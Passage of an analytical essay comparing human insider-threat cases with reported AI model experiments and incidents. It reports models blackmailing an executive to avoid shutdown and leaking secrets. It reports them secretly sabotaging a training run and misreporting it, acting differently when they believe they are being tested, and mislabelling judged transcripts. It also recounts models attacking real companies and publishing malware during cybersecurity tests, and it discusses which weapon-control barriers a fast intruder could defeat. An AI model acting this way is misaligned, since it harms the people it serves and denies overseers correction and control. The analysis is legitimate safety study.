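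Cases since 2015 follow the older pattern. Court Watch reported that two Navy sailors sold information to China for a combined total of less than $30,000. In July 2025 a retired Army officer pleaded guilty to sharing intelligence on the war in Ukraine through a dating app, according to *US–Russia Espionage Dynamics amid the War in Ukraine* by the research institute BISI.

### John Walker and the Navy's keys

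Walker also disclosed information and never tried to command anything, but the key lists he sold were more powerful than a report. The Navy scrambled its radio messages with cipher machines whose settings changed regularly. Operators looked up the settings in a key list, and anyone with the right machine and list could read the messages.

In October 1967 Walker was a warrant officer on watch duty at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the next month's settings for one machine, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). After that he relied mostly on his official access. His job included handling the secret messages, and as an armed forces courier he could carry documents out to his quarters, where he photographed them. When his clearance came up for renewal, he forged the papers. He left the Navy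 in 1976 and ran a ring of a friend, his brother and his son.

Walker's key lists became more valuable in January 1968, when North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo* with a widely used cipher machine on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed services had always assumed that a captured machine was useless without the key lists. But Walker was supplying them.

A KGB defector later told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. In *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Smith (1997), a Navy captain, doubted that most of these were much use in day-to-day operations, because they were probably months old by the time the Soviets read them. He thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned from the messages about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons. Walker himself said he had mostly handed over old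 key lists. According to USNI News, few people believe him, but old lists would help explain the delay.

The Navy had hints that something was wrong, because Soviet ships kept turning up in exactly the right place to watch its exercises. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable habits. Smith suggests they did not suspect the ciphers because the NSA, which was responsible for them, may have been reluctant to believe they had failed, and because replacing them worldwide would have been enormously expensive.

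Walker's former wife, Barbara, turned him in. She had found classified documents in a grocery bag within a year of his first visit to the embassy, but she did not go to the FBI until November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. A supervisor found the report during a routine check of inactive files, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, almost 18 years after he began spying.

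In principle, someone who holds a current key of this kind can write messages that look genuine as well as read real ones, which would be a step towards giving orders. Neither account suggests that the Soviets tried this, and a forged order would have risked revealing their source.

### Ana Montes and the analysis of Cuba

Cuba recruited Ana Montes as a spy in 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005). The following year she became an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she stayed until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. She became the agency's leading specialist on Cuba, and George Tenet, then the deputy director of central intelligence, presented her with an award.

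She used her reading access to give Cuba military secrets for 16 years. The Washington Times (2003) reported that a senior official at her agency thought some of the material had probably reached Russia and China too. The full damage may never be known, according to CNN (2016).

Unlike Walker, Montes also wrote analysis that other officials read. In 1998 her agency produced a report concluding that Cuba no longer posed a military threat to the United States, and RealClearWorld's *Underestimating Cuba's Espionage Threat* (2008) attributes much of it to her. She could not give orders, but she could influence the orders of officials who relied on her analysis.

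It is hard to judge how far she distorted that picture. Cuba had lost its Soviet subsidies several years earlier and its armed forces had shrunk badly, so an honest analyst might well have written the same sentence. Influence of this kind is difficult to detect because a slanted judgement, unlike a stolen document, looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Montes first came under suspicion in 1994 but kept her job for another seven years.

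### Joshua Schulte and stolen hacking tools

The distinction between disclosing information and seizing a weapon doesn't hold for hacking tools, because the information is itself a weapon. An attacker needs only a working copy of the program.

Joshua Schulte wrote such tools for the CIA. After he fell out with a colleague, his managers took away some of his administrator rights. Prosecutors said that in April 2016 he used access his managers had overlooked to return a server to an earlier state, in which he still had those rights. He copied the backups, put the server back as it had been and deleted the logs of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered crimes involving child sexual abuse images.

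Schulte went further than Manning or Snowden by altering the system to restore privileges his employer had removed, and then altering it again to hide the evidence. He also knew how to run the tools he took, so he arguably had working control of a weapon, though there is no sign that he attacked anyone with it. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code.

The NSA fared worse when its own hacking tools were stolen, in a case unrelated to Schulte. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 the WannaCry program used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries, locking files and forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments. The next month NotPetya, which the United States blames on Russian military intelligence, used the same tool in an attack on Ukraine that spread around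 the world. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so the theft may not have involved an insider. The theft still shows how much harm such files can cause once they get out, even if the thief never gives an order or touches a military system.

Some ordinary documents are also nearly as dangerous as weapons. Brian Orr, a civilian engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011 and retired, taking training materials and technical data on the network that controls military satellites. He sold them for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China. Herbig writes that the data could have let someone seriously disrupt or destroy the satellite system.

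### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Terry Childs, an engineer, ran the main computer network of the city of San Francisco, and by 2008 he was the only person with the passwords to administer it. When his managers asked for them that July, he refused or gave false ones. Police arrested him, but he withheld the passwords until Mayor Gavin Newsom visited him in jail and persuaded him to hand them over. The city could not administer the network for about 12 days, although it kept running normally.

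Childs said he was protecting the system from people who were not competent to run it. A jury convicted him in 2010 of denying the city access to its computers, and he received a four-year sentence.

His job gave him everything he needed. He did not have to break in or steal a colleague's login, because the city had let its control of the network depend on his cooperation. His control fell short of seizure, since a city network is not a weapon and nobody took orders from him. But he held write access against the city's will, which none of the three leakers attempted. Snowden, who had crashed several servers by accident, had some of the same power but did not use it that way.

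Band and colleagues compared saboteurs and spies in 2006, in research that Herbig summarises, and found that the two groups had much in common. Stressful events often preceded both crimes, employers often overlooked broken rules, and weak access controls made both crimes easier. If this is right, the same weakness can lead to a leak or to sabotage, depending on what the insider wants.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

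In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, eventually became the FBI's main suspect. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

If that is right, Ivins is a clear counterexample to the pattern of the three leakers, because he was a vetted government employee who took a biological weapon from his workplace and killed people with it. He would not have needed to defeat any safeguard, since handling anthrax was his job. The laboratory's controls kept strangers away from the spores but depended on the staff being trustworthy.

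No court ever tested the evidence, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI had linked the spores to a flask in his care and found that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory before the letters went out. But more than 100 other people also had access to spores from that flask, and the FBI ruled them out by conventional detective work. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the science at the FBI's request reported in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues also doubted that he could have dried so much powder in the laboratory without anyone noticing.

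The circumstantial case against Ivins is fairly strong, and no better suspect has emerged. It seems reasonable to treat him as a probable but unproven case of seizure.

### Nidal Hasan and Aaron Alexis

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defence contractor, killed 12 at the Washington Navy Yard. Both were trusted insiders. Herbig notes that Alexis had passed repeated background investigations and had sought help for mental health problems in the month before the attack.

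Hasan and Alexis used their access to get through the gate. Hasan was an officer, but he did not use his rank to give orders. He attacked with a pistol he had bought at a shop, in a building where he knew he would find unarmed soldiers. Alexis used his valid pass to carry in a shotgun, and during the attack he also took a pistol from a guard he had shot. Taking the pistol fits the literal definition of seizure, but the pistol added little to what he had brought.

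Neither man needed to read a classified file to kill people. Their cases matter here because a list of leakers would leave them out, yet together they killed far more people than anyone has been able to trace to Manning's documents.

### Who is missing from the record

Public leakers are visible by design, whereas a spy's success depends on nobody finding out.

The security writer Schneier (2013) argued in *How Many Leakers Came Before Snowden?* that if the NSA could not tell what Snowden had taken even after he went public, he was unlikely to be the first person to take large numbers of files, and his predecessors had probably worked for countries such as Russia or China. Schneier had no earlier case to cite, but one emerged in August 2016, when the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking classified material home from the NSA and other agencies for about 20 years. Prosecutors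 never accused Martin of passing it to anyone. A CIA task force similarly concluded that if WikiLeaks had not published the files Schulte stole, the agency might never have known they were gone.

Not all undetected cases weaken the argument from the three leakers. A seized warship or missile battery would be hard to hide, so most undetected insiders are probably disclosing secrets too. Counting them would probably make disclosure an even larger share of the total. But an insider who quietly alters records or slants assessments, as Montes may have done, could go unnoticed for as long as any spy.

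Attempts that failed early are also missing from the record. Sims points out that nobody can count the potential offenders whom vetting turned away. Nor can anyone count the people who wanted to take control of a weapon but gave up, or were stopped by a colleague before the case reached court.

The choice of job matters at least as much. Manning was an analyst, and Snowden and Teixeira were mainly technicians. None of them commanded troops. Officers who do command troops often seize control instead of leaking when they turn on their governments. In Chile in 1973, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew President Salvador Allende less than three weeks after Allende had put him in charge of the army. In Niger in 2023, the head of the presidential guard detained the president he was supposed to protect. Samuel Doe was only a master sergeant when he and a small group of men killed Liberia's president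 in 1980 and took over the country.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted more than 450 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. None of the successful ones took place in the United States, and most were in countries with much weaker institutions, so they are a poor guide to what an American colonel would do. But they show that some trusted insiders do more than leak. The claim that insiders only leak describes people whose jobs consist of handling information. It would be a fair guide to an AI model in such a job, but a much worse one if the military also gave the model a part in directing forces.

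### What zero seizures can prove

Suppose that some fixed share of the insiders who misuse their access, *p*, go on to seize a weapon or command. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no seizures among *n* such insiders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three insiders, the limit is 63 percent. If 63 percent of insiders who went wrong tried to seize control and succeeded, a sample of three would still include none who did about one time in twenty. The true rate is surely far lower, but the reason for thinking so has to come from outside these three cases.

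With no seizures in a larger sample of 200 insiders, the limit drops to 1.5 percent. For large samples, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Herbig studied 209 people, so a similar limit would apply to her data if it included no seizures. Leaving out the 62 who held no clearance would raise the limit to about 2 percent.

The formula assumes that the sample was chosen without regard to the outcome, but Herbig's database includes only people who had committed espionage or a related offence. Someone who seized control of a weapon without spying would have faced other charges and would not appear in it. Her data would therefore contain few or no seizures whatever the true rate was. The sample of three leakers has the same defect.

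A fair test would need a list of cleared insiders who misused their access in any way, and nobody has published one. If the FBI is right about Ivins, the list would include him, and a single seizure among 200 cases would raise the limit from 1.5 percent to a little over 2 percent. The list might also include Schulte, depending on whether a stolen hacking tool counts as a weapon.

Even a limit based on a proper list would apply only to people like those on it. Herbig's sample consists largely of enlisted personnel, civil servants and contractors. About half of them mainly wanted money, which is much easier to get by selling a document than by taking over a missile battery. A low rate among them would be weak evidence about insiders who had different aims or already controlled weapons. And a rate of 1.5 percent would still mean three seizures, on average, among another 200 such insiders.

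## Why access to documents did not give control of weapons

The seizure rate, *p*, is *a* × *s*, where *a* is the share of misbehaving insiders who try to seize a weapon or command and *s* is the share of those attempts that succeed. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira seized neither, which could be because they did not want control (*a* near zero) or because they could not have got it (*s* near zero). A forecast about AI models has to separate these explanations, because only the barriers to seizing control can be expected to apply to a model too.

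### What the three said they wanted

According to O'Brien's transcript, Manning wanted a public debate about the wars and hoped that long study of the war reports might lead people to reconsider whether to fight such campaigns at all. She had first planned to give the helicopter video to Reuters in London, to help the agency prevent similar deaths. All of these plans depended on other people seeing the material, and a weapon would not have helped with any of them.

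In the interview broadcast by Democracy Now!, Glenn Greenwald asked Snowden what he could have done if he had wanted to harm the United States. Snowden said he had access to the names of everyone at the NSA and of undercover agents abroad, and that someone in his position could have sold secrets to Russia. He also listed shutting down the surveillance system, but everything else he described was a worse kind of leak. Later that year he said he had wanted to give society "a chance to determine if it should change itself", DW reported.

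Teixeira told his court-martial that he had meant to "expose and correct the lies" of the Biden administration, according to Good Morning America. He later said from prison that he had wanted to "educate the people" and would do it again (Fonseca, 2025, *Teixeira says he would leak military secrets again*). Prosecutors thought his motive was "an obsessive need to talk", but both explanations suggest that he wanted people to listen to him.

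All three had reasons to present their motives favorably, but their conduct fits what they said. They spent months collecting material to read or publish, and no published finding describes any of them trying to operate a weapon or issue a military order. For these three people, *a* was probably close to zero.

### Why an untried barrier is weak evidence

Around 1960, American visitors to air bases in Germany and Turkey found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with US nuclear weapons, ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, according to O'Reilly's *Nuclear Command and Control*. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission.

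No pilot is known to have tried, so nobody could tell from the sentries' perfect record whether one of them would have stopped an aircraft. President Kennedy did not rely on that record, and in 1962 he ordered coded locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe.

The sample of three leakers has the same problem. Suppose that one insider in a hundred tries to seize control and half of those attempts succeed. Then *p* is 0.5 percent, and a sample of three would include no seizures 98.5 percent of the time. With perfect barriers, the figure would be 100 percent. The record fits both cases almost equally well, so it is almost no evidence of how well the barriers work.

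If all three had tried to take control of weapons, and half of such attempts normally succeed, they would all have failed only one time in eight. Three failures would have been real evidence that the barriers were strong. The only barriers they tested were those against copying and removing files, which stopped none of them.

Evidence about the barriers around weapons has to come from how those systems work, and from people who have attacked them on purpose.

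### Separate networks

Manning took the war reports from a database used for reporting. It held over a hundred types of report, and thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used it. Someone who changed an entry could mislead its readers, but the change would not move a vehicle or aim a gun, because other computers and people do that.

Some weapons have no outside connection. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), some weapon programmes said they did not have a particular security plan because they lacked network connectivity. An intruder on a document network would have no electronic route to such a weapon.

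This separation is incomplete and may be weakening. SIPRNet also carries the Global Command and Control System, so an intruder there might reach more than documents. GAO notes that US weapons increasingly rely on networks. Public documents do not fully map the connections, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons, if any, someone could reach from SIPRNet.

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, nuclear forces have their own communications network, which links the president to every unit that can use nuclear weapons. The same handbook says that modern systems must be able to run on "internet-like networks". Technology similar to the internet's may bring some of its weaknesses, even without a connection to it.

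### One false order, step by step

Suppose an insider with write access to a reporting network wants a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, to attack a village. Manning's statement describes how information moved between units in Iraq, which makes it possible to follow the attempt in outline. At least six things would have to happen:

1. The network would have to accept the message. The reporting database has forms for describing events, so an order would look out of place there, and the insider would probably have to send it some other way.
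2. The battalion's duty officer, called the battle captain, would have to believe it. Orders normally come from the brigade above, whose staff the battle captain deals with regularly and can call.
3. The operations officer and the battalion commander would have to adopt it, although nobody had discussed such an attack with them.
4. A company commander and platoon leaders would have to carry it out. They know the area, and they would ask about routes, support and other friendly units nearby.
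5. Other units would have to provide whatever the attack needed, such as fuel, ammunition or aircraft.
6. Soldiers would have to open fire on what they found when they got there.

If each of the five groups of people had a one in five chance of accepting the order, and they decided independently, it would get through about once in 3,000 attempts. But their decisions would not be independent, because once the battalion commander passes the order on, the company commander receives it from a familiar superior entitled to give it, and has much less reason to doubt it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first two or three people.

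The checks at battalion level also depend on the insider being outside the chain of command. The leaders of military coups did not have to forge anything, because their troops already obeyed them.

A false report would probably get further than a false order. Manning said that a battle captain who learns of an incident may send a quick reaction force, a group of soldiers kept ready for emergencies. If the incident never happened, the order to send them would still be genuine, so checking who gave it would reveal nothing wrong. Someone would have to check whether the incident happened. Real reports start with a platoon that was there, so calling the platoon would expose an invented one. Each headquarters can also correct a report as it moves up, usually over a day or two, but the soldiers may have left by then.

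The insider would have influenced where soldiers went without controlling what they did there. That falls short of seizing control of weapons, but it could still get people killed. In the 2007 helicopter video, Manning said, the crew repeatedly asked for permission to fire on a van, received it and fired. She believed that the people in the van were only trying to help the wounded. Nobody had forged an order, and the crew had asked for authorisation as required, but the procedure did not correct their mistake about whom they were shooting at.

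### Nuclear weapons

The controls on nuclear weapons are much stricter and do not rely on staff noticing that an order seems odd. Only the president can authorise the weapons' use. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers all need a code from someone outside the crew, so even people who work beside a weapon every day lack something they need to use it.

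Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Inside the warhead, a separate safety switch blocks the electrical energy needed for a detonation. It lets that energy through only when it receives one particular pattern of pulses, which shows that a human intends to use the weapon. The weapon cannot store that pattern, so a person has to enter it. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position.

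Under the two-person rule, at least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. They must also pass a reliability programme that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and their superiors keep assessing them.

An administrator with Snowden's access could have read a great deal about nuclear forces without gaining control of a weapon. He would also have needed current codes, certification to handle the weapons and a partner willing to ignore what he was doing.

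An intruder might try to deceive the president with a false warning of attack instead of forging an order from him. But the warning system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, and staff confirm warnings by voice with the sensor sites. Altering one record would not be enough to make a false warning convincing.

These controls depend heavily on nobody being able to forge an order, more so than in ordinary units, because the military also wants nuclear weapons to work whenever the president orders their use. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how planners measure the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions". A battalion commander can ask why headquarters wants a village attacked, but a missile crew's job is to confirm that the message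 is valid and then act on it.

The Department of Defense is describing its own safeguards, and it says that not every weapon has every feature. It sets a limit of one in a billion on the chance that, in normal conditions over its lifetime, a weapon will detonate before it receives the signals that enable and arm it. That limit covers accidents, and no equivalent figure for deliberate misuse is public. The department also runs exercises in which a mock force attacks the defences around nuclear weapons. These exercises are better evidence than a lack of incidents, but the handbook does not give the results.

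### Crews, fuel and maintenance

Someone who got past every electronic barrier would still need other people's labour. A tank needs a crew, fuel and ammunition, and a combat aircraft needs mechanics before and after each flight. An intruder who took over a weapon's computer might be able to disable the weapon or misuse it once. Using it for weeks would require many people to keep cooperating, and they could stop as soon as they realised what was happening.

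Even the military that owns the weapons has difficulty keeping them ready for use. GAO (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that US military readiness had declined over two decades, partly because the services struggled to maintain existing equipment while buying new equipment.

Uncrewed weapons operate without some of these people. The programmes in GAO's annual assessment include an uncrewed aircraft, an uncrewed surface vessel and a very large uncrewed submarine. They have no crew on board who could refuse an order or notice that something was wrong. People still have to fuel, launch and repair these machines, which limits how long an intruder could use them, but the intruder might still be able to carry out one attack.

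### Audits of weapon systems

Repeated tests of the electronic barriers have been much less reassuring than the design documents. In October 2018 GAO published an audit based on cybersecurity test reports, policies and interviews. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, GAO reported that from 2012 to 2017 the Pentagon's testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all weapon systems under development.

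A two-person test team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. Test teams generally worked undetected, and once inside a system they could often move through it and give themselves more privileges. Another system kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders", presumably people with some access close to the system.

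That last result bears most directly on trusted insiders, but Manning had insider access to SIPRNet, not to the computers inside a missile or a ship. The public accounts do not say that any team started from a document network, so the audit does not show that someone with Manning's access could have reached those computers. Full control of a system's computers also does not always mean the ability to fire a weapon. The systems were still in development, and engineers may have fixed the flaws before the systems reached soldiers.

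Even so, strong electronic defences probably don't explain why the three leakers never took control of a weapon. In the audit, people with the right skills quickly got past many of the electronic defences.

The later audits show an uneven response. In March 2021 GAO found some progress, but contracts it examined had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. Contractors have little reason to build protections the government has not ordered. In July 2026 GAO still listed guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into Navy contracts among its priority recommendations.

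GAO's annual assessment, published the same month, found that fewer major weapon programmes had completed cybersecurity assessments before key stages of development than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster development track, four of 19 had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, a similar share to the previous year's three of 12. Several programmes said they had done other cybersecurity testing, or would do it, later than the guidance recommended. Later testing still helps, but flaws are easier to fix when they are found early.

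Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every user and device seeking access, including those already inside the network. This protection is the most relevant to a cleared insider, because getting onto the network does not give someone access to everything on it. More programmes were applying zero-trust principles than a year before. The Pentagon plans to adopt zero trust across its information technology organisations by 2027, but in 2025 it said separate guidance for weapons would come later.

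Weapons may also get less scrutiny in future. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and some remaining staff now oversee weapons outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff told GAO (2026) they worried that the services could use the faster track to avoid some tests.

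Audits since 2018 have mostly measured whether programmes test and plan, not how easily someone could break in, so weapons in service today may be more or less secure than those in the 2018 audit. But the latest figures give little reason to assume the problem has gone away, and AI models have since broken into outside computer systems during tests.

### Which barriers depend on a single, slow intruder

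Some barriers would work equally well however fast an intruder was. A missile crew needs a code from outside, and a warhead's safety switch locks after a wrong pattern, so guessing faster would not help. A program cannot reach an unconnected system unless a person or device carries it there. Refuelling a ship takes about the same time whoever gives the order.

The checks on conventional orders depend much more on human limits. A person who forged an order would soon have to give consistent answers to several offices, each with its own knowledge of the situation, and might also have to alter any other records that staff could compare with the message. One human would probably make a mistake or run out of time. An intruder that could do all of this at once would remove much of that protection, although staff could still call someone they knew on a separate line or speak to them in person.

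A shortage of skilled attackers has also helped protect weapon software. Two testers needed a day to take over one system, and few people have both their skills and the necessary access. If that expertise became easy to get and quick to apply, flaws that have gone unused for years would matter more.

The two-person rule depends on two people making separate judgements. If an agency gave both roles to copies of the same AI model, a single error or aim could get past both checks. The present rule excludes this because both roles must go to people who have passed a medical evaluation and an interview.

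## Experiments and incidents: what AI models did with access

Researchers can put an AI model in the same invented situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time to see how its behaviour changes. Nobody can rerun Manning's deployment to find out what she would have done with a different motive or job. In 2026 AI companies also began to report real cases in which models entered computer systems without authorisation.

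### Sixteen models with access to a company's email

In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each played Alex, an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without a human's approval. Anthropic never instructed Alex to do anything harmful.

In one scenario, Alex read that a new executive, Kyle, was about to have it shut down and replaced. It also read that Kyle was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In another, Alex worked for a military contractor and could see confidential blueprints. Someone who claimed to represent a rival company asked for them.

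The researchers varied two pressures on the model. One was the threat of replacement. The other was a goal conflict, in which Alex's instructions told it to serve American interests and the emails then showed the company adopting a global outlook. The results for eight of the 16 models, as a percentage of 100 runs, were:

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, threat of replacement only | Leaking, goal conflict only |
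|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

How often a model blackmailed was a poor predictor of how often it leaked. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle in these runs but leaked the blueprints in almost half of them. All 16 models leaked at least occasionally, even though the emails guaranteed that Alex would not be shut down or restricted, so self-preservation cannot explain the leaks.

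When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that the pressures caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models are safe without them, because by the same formula as for human insiders, 100 runs without an incident rule out only rates above about 3 percent for any one model.

The particular goal mattered less than the conflict. Claude Opus 4 leaked at least sometimes with each of the eight goals it was given, some of which were direct opposites. The rate ranged from 2 percent, when the instructions put ethical principles first, to 84 percent, when the goal was to protect individual autonomy.

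Explicitly forbidding the behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 percent. Orders from his superiors also failed to stop Teixeira.

In another of the study's scenarios, Kyle was trapped in a server room and would die without help, and Alex could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. With both pressures present, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic called the setup extremely contrived, and left out of the results any model that cancelled the call in more than 1 percent of runs where it had no reason to let Kyle die, because such models had probably misunderstood the situation.

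The experiments came closest to seizure in the scenario where the company had given the model a control that affected someone's physical safety. Most of the models tested were willing to misuse it. None of the three leakers had a comparable control, so their restraint is a poor guide to what a model would do with one.

### From willingness to frequency

These percentages do not estimate how often models blackmail or betray people in ordinary use. That depends on how often a dangerous situation arises as well as on what the model does in it:

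expected harmful acts = sessions × chance of such a situation × chance of harm in that situation

This kind of experiment measures only the last term, and only for a situation the researchers chose. Anthropic's team repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable. The affair and the shutdown also appeared close together in a short set of messages, which may have prompted the models to connect them.

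If a situation like Kyle's arises once in ten million sessions and a model resorts to blackmail half the time, a billion sessions would produce about 50 cases of blackmail. If the situation arises once in ten billion sessions, a billion sessions would probably produce none. The 96 percent rate in the laboratory is equally consistent with either frequency.

A staged scenario can disprove the claim that a model would never do something. It can also identify causes, as the control runs did.

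Monitoring real use gives a better idea of how often such behaviour occurs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of Anthropic's testing of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitors found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses, and found it getting round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000. Both figures cover only what the monitors detected, and even a very low rate can produce many cases in a heavily used model.

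A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. It committed blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that tests could understate the danger. But the model judged the situation and chose its action in the same reasoning, so the experiment does not prove that one caused the other.

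### Newer models

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026). That is a large improvement on Claude Opus 4, but how far it extends beyond this test depends on how Anthropic achieved it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the report, describes several training methods. The obvious one, training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers got the same result from a much smaller set of ordinary conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This model also did better on a broader set of tests that did not resemble its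 training.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to those in a test can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In a later experiment that supports the warning, researchers suppressed the part of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that represents being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*).

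The same researchers looked for new failures in models from six developers, with 20 runs per model in most scenarios. In one, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional version of an AI company and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers considered its objections and told it to drop the matter. The models sent confidential material outside the company, or tried to, in nine of 260 runs. Six of the 13 models never did, but 20 runs per model are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 14 percent.

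That count leaves out a subtler case. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the company's systems blocked its outgoing email and that it could not post in a channel shared with outside researchers. It then turned to a hesitant junior employee who could post there. It gave her the evidence, told her which outside routes were open and helped her word a question that would not look like whistleblowing. It also warned her of the risk to her career. The restriction on the model's account worked as designed, but a person with more access did what the model could not, much as Snowden's colleagues lent him their credentials.

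Another scenario tested sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to a planned training run and lost the argument. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 trials and concealed this in 11 of them. In the clearest example, it secretly replaced a file so that the training run would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, although many blocked or changed the work and told the team.

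In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. The researchers could not rule out that it was acting out what it took to be a story about a rogue AI, though it concealed its interference about as often in the runs where it did not mention a test.

Secret changes of this kind are a misuse of write access, something Manning, Snowden and Teixeira are not known to have attempted. An agency that let a model edit its files would have to consider altered records as well as leaks.

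Lynch and colleagues also found a weakness in using models to check other models. They gave several Claude models transcripts in which another model refused on moral grounds to obey its operator, and asked them to label whether it had obeyed. The researchers told the models that "disobedient" examples would be used to train the refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled 86 percent of the refusals as obedience. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the error rate fell to 17 percent.

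Clearer labelling rules reduced the errors sharply, but many of the models then declined to give a label. The much lower error rates of other companies' models do not show that those models are more reliable judges, because the transcripts involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one model can independently check another with similar training.

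### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet when it should not have. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

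All four took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models had permission to attack only these invented targets. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

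In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the exercise saying that the fictional company's staff installed a certain piece of software. No software with that name existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious version on PyPI, a public registry where programmers download code. It needed well over a thousand steps to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the program before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company that the model had not set out to attack, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the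 company's live database.

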